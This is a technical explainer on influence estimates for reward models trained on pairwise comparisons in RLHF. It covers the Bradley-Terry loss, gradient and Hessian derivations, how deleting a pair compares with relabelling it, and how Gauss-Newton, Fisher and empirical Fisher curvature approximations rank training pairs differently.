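# Influence estimates for reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

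## Reward models, comparison data and influence functions

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on human judgements, mostly comparisons in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Many of the human judgements are careless, biased or open to dispute, so it helps to know how each one affected the reward model.

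An influence estimate approximates, without retraining, how a trained reward model would change if one comparison counted for slightly more, were removed from the training set or had its label reversed. The idea comes from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning, where a training example is usually a single input with a label. Applying it to comparisons requires a somewhat different formula, which has to be approximated for large language models.

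### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the procedure in three steps. OpenAI first fine-tuned its language model GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers. It then collected comparisons between model outputs and trained a reward model on them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scored highly. Mistakes in the reward model carry over into this last step. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that the mistakes grow there, because the language model shifts towards responses that the reward model overrates.

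The reward model is a language model with a different last layer. In an ordinary language model, the last layer converts the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the default design that Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a small linear map with a single output, called the reward head, replaces this layer. The reward head acts on the internal state at the last token, the only position where that state can depend on the full prompt and response. Its output is the reward, r(x, y), for a prompt x and response y.

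Nobody supplies the correct value of r. The training data contain only winners and losers, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking by paired contests, connects the two. Call the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one the margin, m. The preference probability, p, is the probability the model gives to the outcome on the label:

p = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

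Training minimises the negative logarithm of p, averaged over all comparisons. For one comparison the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

When the margin is 0, p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 gives p = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. A margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair against the label, gives a loss of 2.13. Both p and the loss depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

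The Bradley-Terry model is easier to apply in sport or chatbot rankings, where each contestant plays many times, than in reward modelling. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a public ranking of 130 chatbots could draw on more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. No response has enough comparisons of its own to determine its score. The reward model can score it only because all responses share the same weights, and for the same reason a single bad label can shift the scores of unrelated responses.

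### Noise and bias in the labels

The formula allows for some disagreement between annotators. According to Sun and colleagues, it assumes that each response has a fixed true utility, that each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows the same logistic distribution for every pair. Real labels are less regular than these assumptions imply.

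Annotators often disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Labels from a language model match human labels no more closely. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to relabel 155,577 comparisons from Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers. The model's choice matched the visitor's 68% of the time. They also obtained 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity.

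The share of labels that are wrong is harder to estimate. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels at odds with a classifier's predictions, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's widely used set of dialogues) and 47.8% of SHP. The last figure is hard to take literally, since labels with that error rate would give almost no information about which response is better. More likely, the classifier could not reproduce the labels, and its disagreement with a label doesn't show whether the label is wrong or the two responses are close in quality.

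In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements between annotators. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, under a definition that excludes cases where everyone was nearly indifferent. Over 75% of the disagreements involved differences of taste that a majority vote hides, such as preferences about length or technical level, or different readings of an ambiguous prompt. The team's Bradley-Terry models predicted a winner about as decisively for contested pairs as for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when trained on every annotator's vote.

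Random errors partly cancel over a large dataset, but habits that annotators share do not. Lambert notes that annotators favour long answers, certain formatting, answers that flatter or agree with the user (sycophancy), and answers with a good opening. A reward model learns to reward these features along with quality because the loss does not separate them.

Removing doubtful labels mostly failed to help in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from high-confidence ones, but keeping the low-confidence labels was still better than dropping them, and excluding workers with poorer agreement brought no improvement. The main argument for judging a comparison by its effect on the trained model is that a doubtful label can be useful, while a defensible one can do damage if the model learns the wrong habit from it.

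### Deriving the influence function

Write θ for all the trainable weights and ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on comparison i. Training on n comparisons looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss L(θ). Now give comparison k a small extra weight ε, so that the objective becomes L(θ) + ε ℓₖ(θ), and let θ̂(ε) be the new minimiser. At a minimum the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is zero:

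∇L(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇ℓₖ(θ̂(ε)) = 0

This is true for every small ε, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇ℓₖ(θ̂) = 0

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves around its minimum. Solving for the change in the weights:

dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂)

Few people care about the weights as such. They care about some behaviour, which a set of held-out comparisons, the query set, can represent. Let Q(θ) be the loss on the query set. By the chain rule, Q changes at the rate

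influence score of k = −∇Q(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂)

Without the inverse Hessian, this is a dot product that measures whether training on comparison k pushes the weights in a direction that also lowers the query loss. H⁻¹ corrects for the rest of the training set, because one more comparison can move the weights much further in directions that the other comparisons constrain weakly than in directions they constrain strongly.

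A positive score means that giving the comparison more weight raises the query loss, so the comparison is harmful. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this convention for reward models in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, though they call comparisons with positive scores "negatively-contributing". Sign conventions vary across the literature, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses the opposite one because it starts from reducing an example's weight.

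Removing a comparison amounts to setting ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in the query loss is −1/n times the score. This estimates the leave-one-out effect, the actual change after retraining the model without that comparison. For relabelling, Koh and Liang move weight from the original example to its altered version, so the predicted change is the difference between the altered version's score and the original's, divided by n.

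For example, suppose a reward model has a single weight w and gives a reward of w to the longer of two responses and 0 to the shorter, and the longer one won 90 of 100 training comparisons. The loss is lowest where σ(w) = 0.9, at w = 2.197, and its second derivative there is 0.09. The query is a held-out comparison that the shorter response won, and its gradient is 0.9. A training comparison that the shorter response won has the same gradient, so its score is −0.9 × 0.9 / 0.09 = −9, which means the comparison is helpful. Removing it should raise the query loss by 0.090, and retraining on the other 99 raises it by 0.095. A training comparison that the longer response won has a gradient of −0.1 and a score of +1, and removing it lowers the query loss by 0.010, as predicted.

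Each of the ten dissenting comparisons has nine times the influence of a conforming one, because the model fits it badly and its gradient is large. Mislabelled pairs often stand out for this reason, but so do correctly labelled pairs that are in the minority. The signs depend entirely on the query. If the query is a held-out comparison that the longer response won, the dissenting comparisons become harmful and the others helpful. Min and colleagues therefore stress the choice of query set. A set in which concise responses win identifies comparisons that favour longer responses, and a set labelled by experts shows which comparisons agree with the experts.

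### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible there, and that the change in weight is small. All three assumptions are questionable for reward models.

Developers seldom train reward models to a minimum of the loss. According to Lambert, they most commonly make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can have directions of negative curvature, and the influence formula then no longer has a clear interpretation. The Hessian can also fail to be invertible because the data are comparisons. If the reward head includes a constant term, that term cancels out of every margin, so the loss is flat in its direction. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive constant λ to the diagonal of the matrix. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*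 also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is related but has no negative curvature for losses of this kind.

Koh and Liang tested how much such violations matter. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, where the assumptions hold, predicted and actual leave-one-out effects matched closely. They then trained a small convolutional network that had not converged and whose Hessian was not positive definite. With damping, predicted and actual effects still had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This result is encouraging, but the test was mild because the network had 2,616 weights and retraining started from the weights already found instead of from scratch.

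Removing one comparison from many thousands is usually a small change. In the one-weight model with only ten comparisons, split nine to one, the formula predicts that removing the one that disagrees raises w by 1. In fact, because the remaining nine all agree, no finite w minimizes the loss, and w grows for as long as training continues. Groups of related comparisons raise a similar difficulty. The InstructGPT labelers ranked up to nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 comparisons. Removing one leaves 35 others with much the same information, so its individual effect can be tiny even though removing all 36 has a large effect.

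### The cost of the inverse, and LoRA

For a reward model with d weights trained on n comparisons, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of nd² + d³ operations. With eight billion weights, the matrix would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many for any computer to store.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) shrinks d by freezing the original weights and training two thin matrices for each selected weight matrix. The model adds the product of these two matrices to the frozen one. Min and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 to train a reward model based on Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-weight language model, which left about 42 million weights to train.

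That is about half a percent of the original number, but the Hessian is still far too large, with 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries that take up roughly seven petabytes at four bytes each. The gradients are also large. Each takes up 160 megabytes, so the gradients for a training set of 15,000 comparisons, the size Min and colleagues used, fill 2.4 terabytes. The problem is manageable because computing the score requires only the product H⁻¹∇Q, a single vector with one entry per weight, and not the inverse itself. Koh and Liang compute that vector once for each query and then take its dot product with every training gradient. Practical methods differ mostly in how they approximate the product, and some leave out the curvature altogether.

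### What changes when the example is a pair

The derivation works for any smooth loss, so the same formula applies to comparisons, with a different gradient, curvature and query. The training gradient is the difference between the two responses' reward gradients, scaled by one minus the preference probability. Each comparison contributes curvature mainly along that difference, and contributes little when its preference probability is close to 0 or 1. A held-out comparison replaces the usual test example, and one can estimate influence on either its loss or its margin. The reward of a single response is a poor query because comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't fix a constant added to all the rewards for that prompt.

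## The gradient of a comparison

The loss on a comparison depends on the weights only through the margin. By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore the derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m, which is −(1−p), times the gradient of the margin. The margin is one reward minus another, so its gradient is the gradient difference, Δg = ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected). Together:

∇ℓ = −(1−p) Δg

The model's error on the pair, 1−p, is the probability it gives to the outcome that contradicts the label. The error is near 0 when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one and near 1 when it scores far below. Δg has one entry for each trainable weight and gives the direction in which the margin grows fastest. A gradient descent step on the pair moves the weights along Δg, and 1−p scales the step.

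The same two factors appear in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats the log-probability of a response, relative to a reference model, as its reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a naive version without the error factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

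Putting the gradient into the influence formula gives

influence score of k = (1−pₖ) ∇Qᵀ H⁻¹ Δgₖ

A comparison can therefore have a low score because the model already fits it, because its two responses have similar reward gradients, or because Δg has little to do with the query.

### What the two responses share

The subtraction in Δg removes whatever the two reward gradients have in common. This is easiest to see in the reward head, where the reward is w·h plus a constant, with h the internal state at the last token. The gradient of the reward with respect to w is h, so Δg is the difference between the two internal states. A feature that has the same value for both responses, perhaps because it encodes the topic of the prompt, contributes nothing to the gradient, however large it is. With fixed features and a linear reward, training is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between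 the two responses' features. Sun and colleagues trace this version of the model to work by Springall in 1973.

Suppose the chosen response has features (3, 1), the rejected one has features (3, 0), and the head weights are (1, 1). The rewards are 4 and 3, so m = 1 and p = 0.731. The gradient is

∇ℓ = −0.269 · (0, 1)

The shared 3 cancels, so only the second weight changes. If the label is flipped, the margin becomes −1, the error becomes 0.731 and Δg becomes (0, −1), so the gradient is +0.731 · (0, 1). Flipping the label therefore reverses the gradient's sign and multiplies its size by 2.7. In general the factor is p/(1−p), which equals eᵐ. It is about 20 for a pair with a margin of 3, and less than 1 for a pair that the model ranks against its label.

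The gradients of the two rewards cancel less completely deeper in the network. Both responses follow the same prompt, but a weight that helps process the prompt can still affect the two rewards by different amounts, and only the equal part of those effects cancels.

### Deleting a suspect pair or relabelling it

Removing a pair takes −(1−p)Δg out of the sum of training gradients, which changes the sum by (1−p)Δg. Relabelling the pair replaces that term with +pΔg, which changes the sum by pΔg + (1−p)Δg = Δg, whatever p is. In the example, removal changes the sum by 0.269 · (0, 1) and relabelling changes it by (0, 1), which is 3.7 times as much.

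The estimated effects of removing and relabelling a pair therefore have the same sign for any query, and the effect of relabelling is larger by a factor of 1/(1−p). If removing a pair should lower the query loss, relabelling it should lower the loss further, even if the original label is correct. Influence scores therefore cannot be used to decide whether to remove a pair or relabel it.

The choice between removal and relabelling affects which pairs rank highest. If a model has learned a wrong label so well that p = 0.99, removing the pair changes the sum by only 0.01Δg, so the pair ranks low by influence score. Relabelling it would change the sum by Δg, a hundred times as much. Anyone looking for labels to reverse should therefore sort by the score divided by 1−p.

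Results from ordinary classification agree with the arithmetic. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, used the gradient with the new label minus the gradient with the old one to find the fewest training points whose relabelling would reverse a logistic regression model's prediction. With 30% of the training labels deliberately flipped, reversing a wrong prediction on a hate-speech dataset took an average of 64 relabelled points, or 125 removed points with the better of two removal algorithms. On a loan dataset the figures were about 35 and 73. These set sizes are estimates, and when the team relabelled such sets and retrained the model, the prediction changed in 51% to 87% of cases across five datasets.

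The argument for deleting suspect pairs rather than reversing their labels is that many of them are correctly labelled. Min and colleagues asked people to check the 100 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data that had the most harmful scores for a query set of concise answers. The checkers judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties, compared with 13, 69 and 18 in a random sample. Reversing all 100 labels would correct 47 but make 38 correct ones wrong, so the number of wrong labels would fall only from 47 to 38. Deleting all 100 pairs would remove the 47 wrong labels, but also the 38 correct ones. Min and colleagues also found that reversing a few of the most harmful labels and retraining made the reward model more accurate, but they had planted wrong labels in that training data and measured accuracy on the same sets they had used as queries.

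In a broader test, deleting suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning comparison data by training Llama-3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data and scoring its answers with a separate reward model. They tested five ways of flagging suspect pairs with both deletion and label reversal on four datasets, and deletion gave the higher average reward in 16 of the 20 cases. The best method overall deleted pairs when a majority of six reward models disagreed with the label. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this method raised the average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the same labels lowered the average to 3.2.

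Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that this method flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and some had correct labels. Reversing the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and it makes a correct label wrong. None of the 13 methods used influence scores, and the models were language models trained with DPO, but the same reasoning should apply to pairs flagged by influence scores for reward models. Deleting flagged pairs is the safer default, and relabelling makes sense when someone has checked the label independently.

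### Pairs with similar responses

The length of a pair's gradient is (1−p) times the length of Δg. In *When Distance Distracts*, first posted in December 2025, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined how the length of Δg affects reward models. In the reward head, this length is exactly the distance between the internal states for the two responses, which they call the representation distance. For the rest of the network, they prove only an upper bound proportional to this distance, under a smoothness assumption. Their measurements suggest that the distance is still a good guide to the length of the full Δg. The correlation between the two was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, a two-billion-weight model from Google. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training.

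To separate distance from error, they grouped pairs with nearly the same margin. Within each group, the gradient still grew with the distance. They also compared the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons for testing reward models. On average, the two responses in a pair were closest together in the Reasoning category, which also had the smallest gradients. Many pairs in that category contain two nearly identical programs, one with a bug. In one pair, both programs are meant to find the largest prime factor of n, but the faulty one checks whether n is prime instead of whether the candidate factor j is.

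They then trained reward models with a modified loss, NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by the pair's own distance. They tested it with both language models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons. In all four settings, accuracy on Reasoning pairs was higher than with the standard loss, by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy across the categories was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher. When they repeated the experiment with five random seeds on 40,000 comparisons, the gain on Reasoning was 5.2 points (±2.1), and no other category changed by more than about half a point. The models trained with the standard loss had evidently learned too little from close pairs.

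Pairs of near-identical responses therefore tend to get low influence scores even when they are mislabelled. Suppose two responses have features (3, 0.1) and (3, 0), the first is better, and the annotator picked the second. With weights of (1, 1), the error is 0.525, but the gradient's length is only 0.053. The correctly labelled pair in the earlier example has a gradient five times as long. A search that starts from the largest scores can reach many correct labels on dissimilar responses before it reaches this wrong one.

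The low score can still be an accurate estimate, since removing the pair may hardly change the model, but it is weak evidence of whether the label is right. The inverse Hessian partly offsets the effect when few other comparisons differ in the same direction, although damping limits this correction.

Dividing every score by the representation distance would rank close pairs higher, but not all of them deserve attention. Xie and colleagues distinguish near-duplicates, where the preference carries little information, from pairs with a small but decisive difference. They expected the close pairs in their own data to be mostly of the second kind, because the datasets were curated and they had filtered out pairs with identical ratings. They warn that in noisier data, normalising by distance could amplify the noise.

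### Loss, margin or a single reward

An influence score also depends on the quantity used as the query. For one held-out pair q, the obvious choices are its loss, with gradient −(1−p_q)Δg_q, and its margin, with gradient Δg_q. The score for the loss is the score for the margin multiplied by −(1−p_q). The two scores therefore rank the training comparisons in opposite orders, and a positive score for the margin means that the comparison helps.

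With many held-out pairs, the loss and the summed margin can rank the training comparisons differently. The loss weights each pair by 1−p_q, so a pair with p_q = 0.1 counts 90 times as much as one with p_q = 0.99, while the summed margin counts them equally. The loss therefore emphasizes the pairs that the model gets wrong, which is useful if the held-out labels are reliable. If they aren't, a good model will give the mislabelled pairs a low p_q, these pairs will dominate the query, and the training comparisons that moved the model toward the right answer will look harmful.

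The margin is less sensitive to such errors, but an increase from 5 to 6 counts in full even though it changes no ranking. It is the natural choice for explaining why a model prefers one particular answer to another, because this requires no label.

Comparisons determine the reward of a single response only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding any function of the prompt, C(x), to the rewards doesn't change the training loss. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point. More comparisons of the same kind don't remove this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses such ambiguities for several kinds of data and notes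 that they can remain even with infinite data.

The earlier example shows how this affects the query. A gradient step of size η on the pair with features (3, 1) and (3, 0) raises the second weight by 0.269η. This raises the chosen response's reward by 0.269η and leaves the rejected response's reward unchanged. Subtracting 1 from the second feature of both responses gives (3, 0) and (3, −1). The margin and its gradient stay the same for any weights, so training is identical. But the same step now leaves the chosen response's reward unchanged and lowers the rejected response's reward by 0.269η. If 0.5 is subtracted instead, the step raises the chosen reward and lowers the rejected reward by equal amounts.

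Comparing responses to this prompt cannot show which of these descriptions is right. An influence score for a single reward is still an ordinary finite number, because the training gradients have no component in the directions that only shift a prompt's rewards together, and so the formula treats those shifts as zero. The score describes how one particular network's output would change, but the same comparisons would support a different score in an equivalent network.

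The undetermined level matters little when a reward model is used for its usual purpose, training a language model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal language model in the standard form of RLHF, which penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model. The level does matter when someone compares raw rewards across prompts or reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues faced this problem when they combined several reward models, because the median or minimum of the models' rewards is meaningless if each model has its own C(x).

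Their remedy was a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the rewards towards +m/2 and −m/2. This makes a single reward well defined, but when a prompt has only one pair, that reward carries almost the same information as the margin. The penalty also adds a term to the training gradient in which the shared parts of the two reward gradients add up instead of cancelling.

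Other remedies need data beyond the ordinary comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds labels for individual responses to determine the level of the reward. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts, mainly because the differences in quality are larger and annotators should make fewer mistakes. Enough such comparisons would also leave only one undetermined constant for the whole dataset, instead of one per prompt. Even then, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, rewards are comparable only between kinds of responses that similar training comparisons connect. With ordinary comparisons alone, the simplest query about one response is its margin over a fixed reference answer to the same prompt.

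### The chosen or the rejected response alone

The influence of a training comparison can be split in the same way, into a part from the chosen response and a part from the rejected one, because the gradient is −(1−p)∇r(chosen) plus (1−p)∇r(rejected). But the split depends on what the two responses share, which has no effect on training. In the example, the two parts are −0.269 · (3, 1) and +0.269 · (3, 0), with lengths of 0.85 and 0.81. Each is about three times as long as their sum, and most of each comes from the shared feature. Shifting the features of both responses by the same amount would change the split again.

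Retraining also cannot check such a split, because a comparison with one response missing has no loss. It can test the effect of replacing the rejected response with another, which the formula for relabelling also estimates. It can also test the effect of removing a response from the whole dataset. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight comparisons, and the sum of their scores gives a first estimate of the effect of removing it.

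Even the direction in which each reward moves is uncertain. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyse this for DPO and note that the loss for reward models has the same general form. Write g₊ and g₋ for the chosen and rejected responses' reward gradients. A small gradient step of size η on their pair changes the rewards by approximately

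- chosen: η(1−p)(‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋)
- rejected: η(1−p)(g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)

The difference between these changes is η(1−p)‖Δg‖², so the margin never shrinks. But if the gradients overlap enough and differ in length, both rewards move in the same direction. With features (3, 2) for the chosen response and (3, 1) for the rejected one, both rewards rise, and the chosen response's reward rises twice as much.

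Yuan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained language models on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one case the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected summaries mostly rose together, and in another they fell together, while the margin grew in both. This is a practical problem for a language model, because an unsafe response that annotators rejected can become more likely. For a reward model, whether both rewards rise or fall depends partly on the arbitrary constant. If annotators preferred a long answer to a short one, an influence estimate can show that the comparison raised the scores of long answers relative to short ones, but not whether long answers gained reward or short ones lost it.

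## The curvature of the comparison loss and its exact inverse

An influence score combines the gradients of the training pair and the query with the inverse Hessian of the average loss. This Hessian is the average of one matrix per pair, and each matrix has a simple form for the Bradley-Terry loss.

### The Hessian of a pair

The gradient −(1−p)Δg depends on the weights in two places, the error 1−p and the gradient difference Δg, so differentiating it again gives two terms. Because p grows at the rate p(1−p) as the margin grows,

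∇²ℓ = p(1−p) ΔgΔgᵀ − (1−p) (∇²r(chosen) − ∇²r(rejected))

Here ΔgΔgᵀ is the outer product of Δg with itself, a matrix with one row and one column per weight. The term that contains it comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the margin. Along a unit vector v, this term contributes a curvature of p(1−p)(v·Δg)², which can't be negative. The other term, the reward curvature, comes from the second derivatives of the two rewards with respect to the weights. It is zero for the weights of the reward head, because the reward is linear in them.

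In the rest of the network the reward curvature can have either sign, and it can outweigh the other term. LoRA gives an easy example because it multiplies two trained matrices. Shrink each matrix to a single number, u and v, and suppose the two responses differ by 1 in their only feature, so that m = uv and Δg = (v, u). LoRA training usually starts with one of the matrices at zero. At u = 0 and v = 1, the margin is 0 and p = 0.5, so the Hessian is

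0.25 · [1 0; 0 0] − 0.5 · [0 1; 1 0] = [0.25 −0.5; −0.5 0]

where semicolons separate the rows. This matrix is indefinite, with a curvature of 0.64 in one direction and −0.39 in the perpendicular one. Inverting it multiplies the gradient in the second direction by −2.6. A training pair that pushes the weights towards a lower query loss along that direction would then count as harmful.

If training in this small model reached a minimum with u and v both nonzero, the reward curvatures of all the pairs would sum to zero, because the condition that makes the total gradient zero also makes this sum zero. This is not guaranteed in larger networks, and reward models seldom reach a minimum.

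### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix

The Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out the reward curvature:

G = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) ΔgᵢΔgᵢᵀ

This amounts to treating every reward as a linear function of the weights near their trained values. G has no negative curvature, so adding any positive damping λ makes it invertible.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the missing term, which is the gap between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix. The bound shrinks with the model's residuals, which for comparisons are the errors 1−p. Because annotators disagree, comparison data rarely allow small errors, so the bound gives only limited assurance that the missing term is small.

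A better reason to trust G comes from the Fisher matrix. This is the average outer product of the loss gradient with itself when the labels are random draws from the model's own predictions. For one pair there are only two cases:

- With probability p the draw agrees with the recorded label. The gradient is −(1−p)Δg and its outer product is (1−p)²ΔgΔgᵀ.
- With probability 1−p the draw contradicts it. The gradient is pΔg and its outer product is p²ΔgΔgᵀ.

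The average carries the weight p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p), so the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix.

The same averaging removes the reward curvature from the Hessian. Reversing the label changes the reward-curvature term from −(1−p) to +p times the same matrix, and the two cancel when weighted by p and 1−p. G is therefore the expected Hessian if annotators choose with the probabilities the model predicts. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a group of similar pairs and the model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.7, the reward curvatures nearly cancel across the group, although the individual errors are 0.3 and 0.7. This cancellation fails where the model is overconfident, and the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained were about as decisive on contested pairs as on agreed ones.

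G also doesn't depend on the labels once the weights are fixed. Reversing a label swaps p with 1−p and changes the sign of Δg, which leaves p(1−p)ΔgΔgᵀ unchanged. A mislabelled pair can distort G only through its effect on the trained weights.

### The empirical Fisher and badly fitted pairs

Many methods use the empirical Fisher instead, including DataInf, a popular approximation for adapter weights. It is the average outer product of the gradients that training actually produces, with the recorded labels:

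F = (1/n) Σ (1−pᵢ)² ΔgᵢΔgᵢᵀ

Despite its name, the empirical Fisher doesn't estimate the Fisher matrix from a sample, because the labels come from the annotators and not from the model. It weights the same outer products as the Gauss-Newton matrix, but differently. A pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.105 in the Gauss-Newton matrix and 0.776 in the empirical Fisher. At a margin of +2, the weights are 0.105 and 0.014. The ratio of the empirical Fisher's weight to the correct Gauss-Newton weight is (1−p)/p, or e⁻ᵐ, so the two weights are equal only at a margin of zero.

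Suppose only pairs with one particular margin use a given direction in weight space. Without damping, their scores are proportional to their error divided by their curvature weight. With the Gauss-Newton matrix this is (1−p)/(p(1−p)) = 1/p, which is 8.4 at a margin of −2 and 1.1 at a margin of +2. With the empirical Fisher it is (1−p)/(1−p)² = 1/(1−p), which is 1.1 at −2 and 8.4 at +2. The two matrices therefore rank the pairs in opposite orders, and the most suspicious pairs would rank low if someone used the empirical Fisher to look for mislabelled pairs among the largest scores.

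Real directions mix good and bad pairs, which weakens the effect. Suppose 102 pairs use one direction, of which 100 have a margin of +2 and two, perhaps mislabelled, have a margin of −2. Another 102 pairs, all with a margin of +2, use a different direction. The true curvature from the p(1−p) terms is the same in both directions, but the empirical Fisher is twice as large in the first because the two bad pairs contribute more than the other 100 together. This halves the score of every pair in the first direction, including the two bad ones, relative to pairs in the second.

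In the earlier example with a single weight, where the longer response won 90 of 100 comparisons, the empirical Fisher at the minimum equals 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, the same as the second derivative. But if training had stopped at w = 1 instead of 2.197, the empirical Fisher would be 0.119 while the Gauss-Newton value would be 0.197, and the scores would be 66% too large. Kunstner and colleagues say the two matrices converge at a minimum if the model can represent the true label probabilities and has enough data for its capacity. They consider both conditions unlikely in practice.

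Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that these conditions hold. In one of their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was close to the Fisher for a well-specified model with 73% accuracy, but far from it for misspecified models with at least 85% accuracy. They also used the two matrices to choose training steps on three small datasets. The empirical Fisher did about as well as the Fisher on one, gave steps of an unsuitable size on another, and gave some steps almost opposite in direction to the Fisher's on the third. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already called the empirical Fisher considerably less useful as a curvature matrix.

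Kunstner and colleagues suggest that training methods based on the empirical Fisher may succeed because it shrinks steps in directions where the gradient is noisy, rather than because it approximates the curvature. Computing influence scores for a fixed model involves no noisy steps, so this benefit does not obviously apply.

The empirical Fisher has no computational advantage either. In general, drawing one label from the model gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation. Comparisons don't require drawing a label, because multiplying each stored loss gradient by √(p/(1−p)) before taking outer products turns the empirical Fisher into the Gauss-Newton matrix. The only extra information needed is the margin.

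### Saturation and damping

The weight p(1−p) peaks at 0.25, when the model gives both responses the same reward, and falls towards zero as the margin grows in either direction. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) points out that comparisons near the peak therefore change a reward model most. At a large positive margin m, the pair is saturated, meaning that its gradient and curvature, which both shrink at about the rate e⁻ᵐ, have become negligible.

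An influence score divides one by the other, so its value for a saturated pair depends on the damping. The table isolates this effect in an artificial model with one parameter, where every pair has Δg = 1 and the same margin. Each entry is an estimate of how fast a held-out pair's margin rises as one training pair gains weight.

| Margin | Gauss-Newton, λ = 0 | Gauss-Newton, λ = 0.0001 | Gauss-Newton, λ = 0.01 | Empirical Fisher, λ = 0.01 |
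|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 8.39 | 8.38 | 7.66 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 4.92 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Without damping, a pair with a margin of 8 has about the same influence as one with a margin of 5, although its gradient is 20 times smaller. With λ = 0.01, the influence of the pair with a margin of 8 almost disappears. The empirical Fisher column rises and then falls, peaking where (1−p)² equals λ. Damping moves that peak but doesn't restore the right order of influences.

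It isn't obvious which score is right for saturated pairs, but one near zero is probably more realistic for a reward model trained for one pass over its data. The undamped score assumes that after a change in the data, training would continue until the weights had moved all the way along an almost flat direction, and one pass is too short for that.

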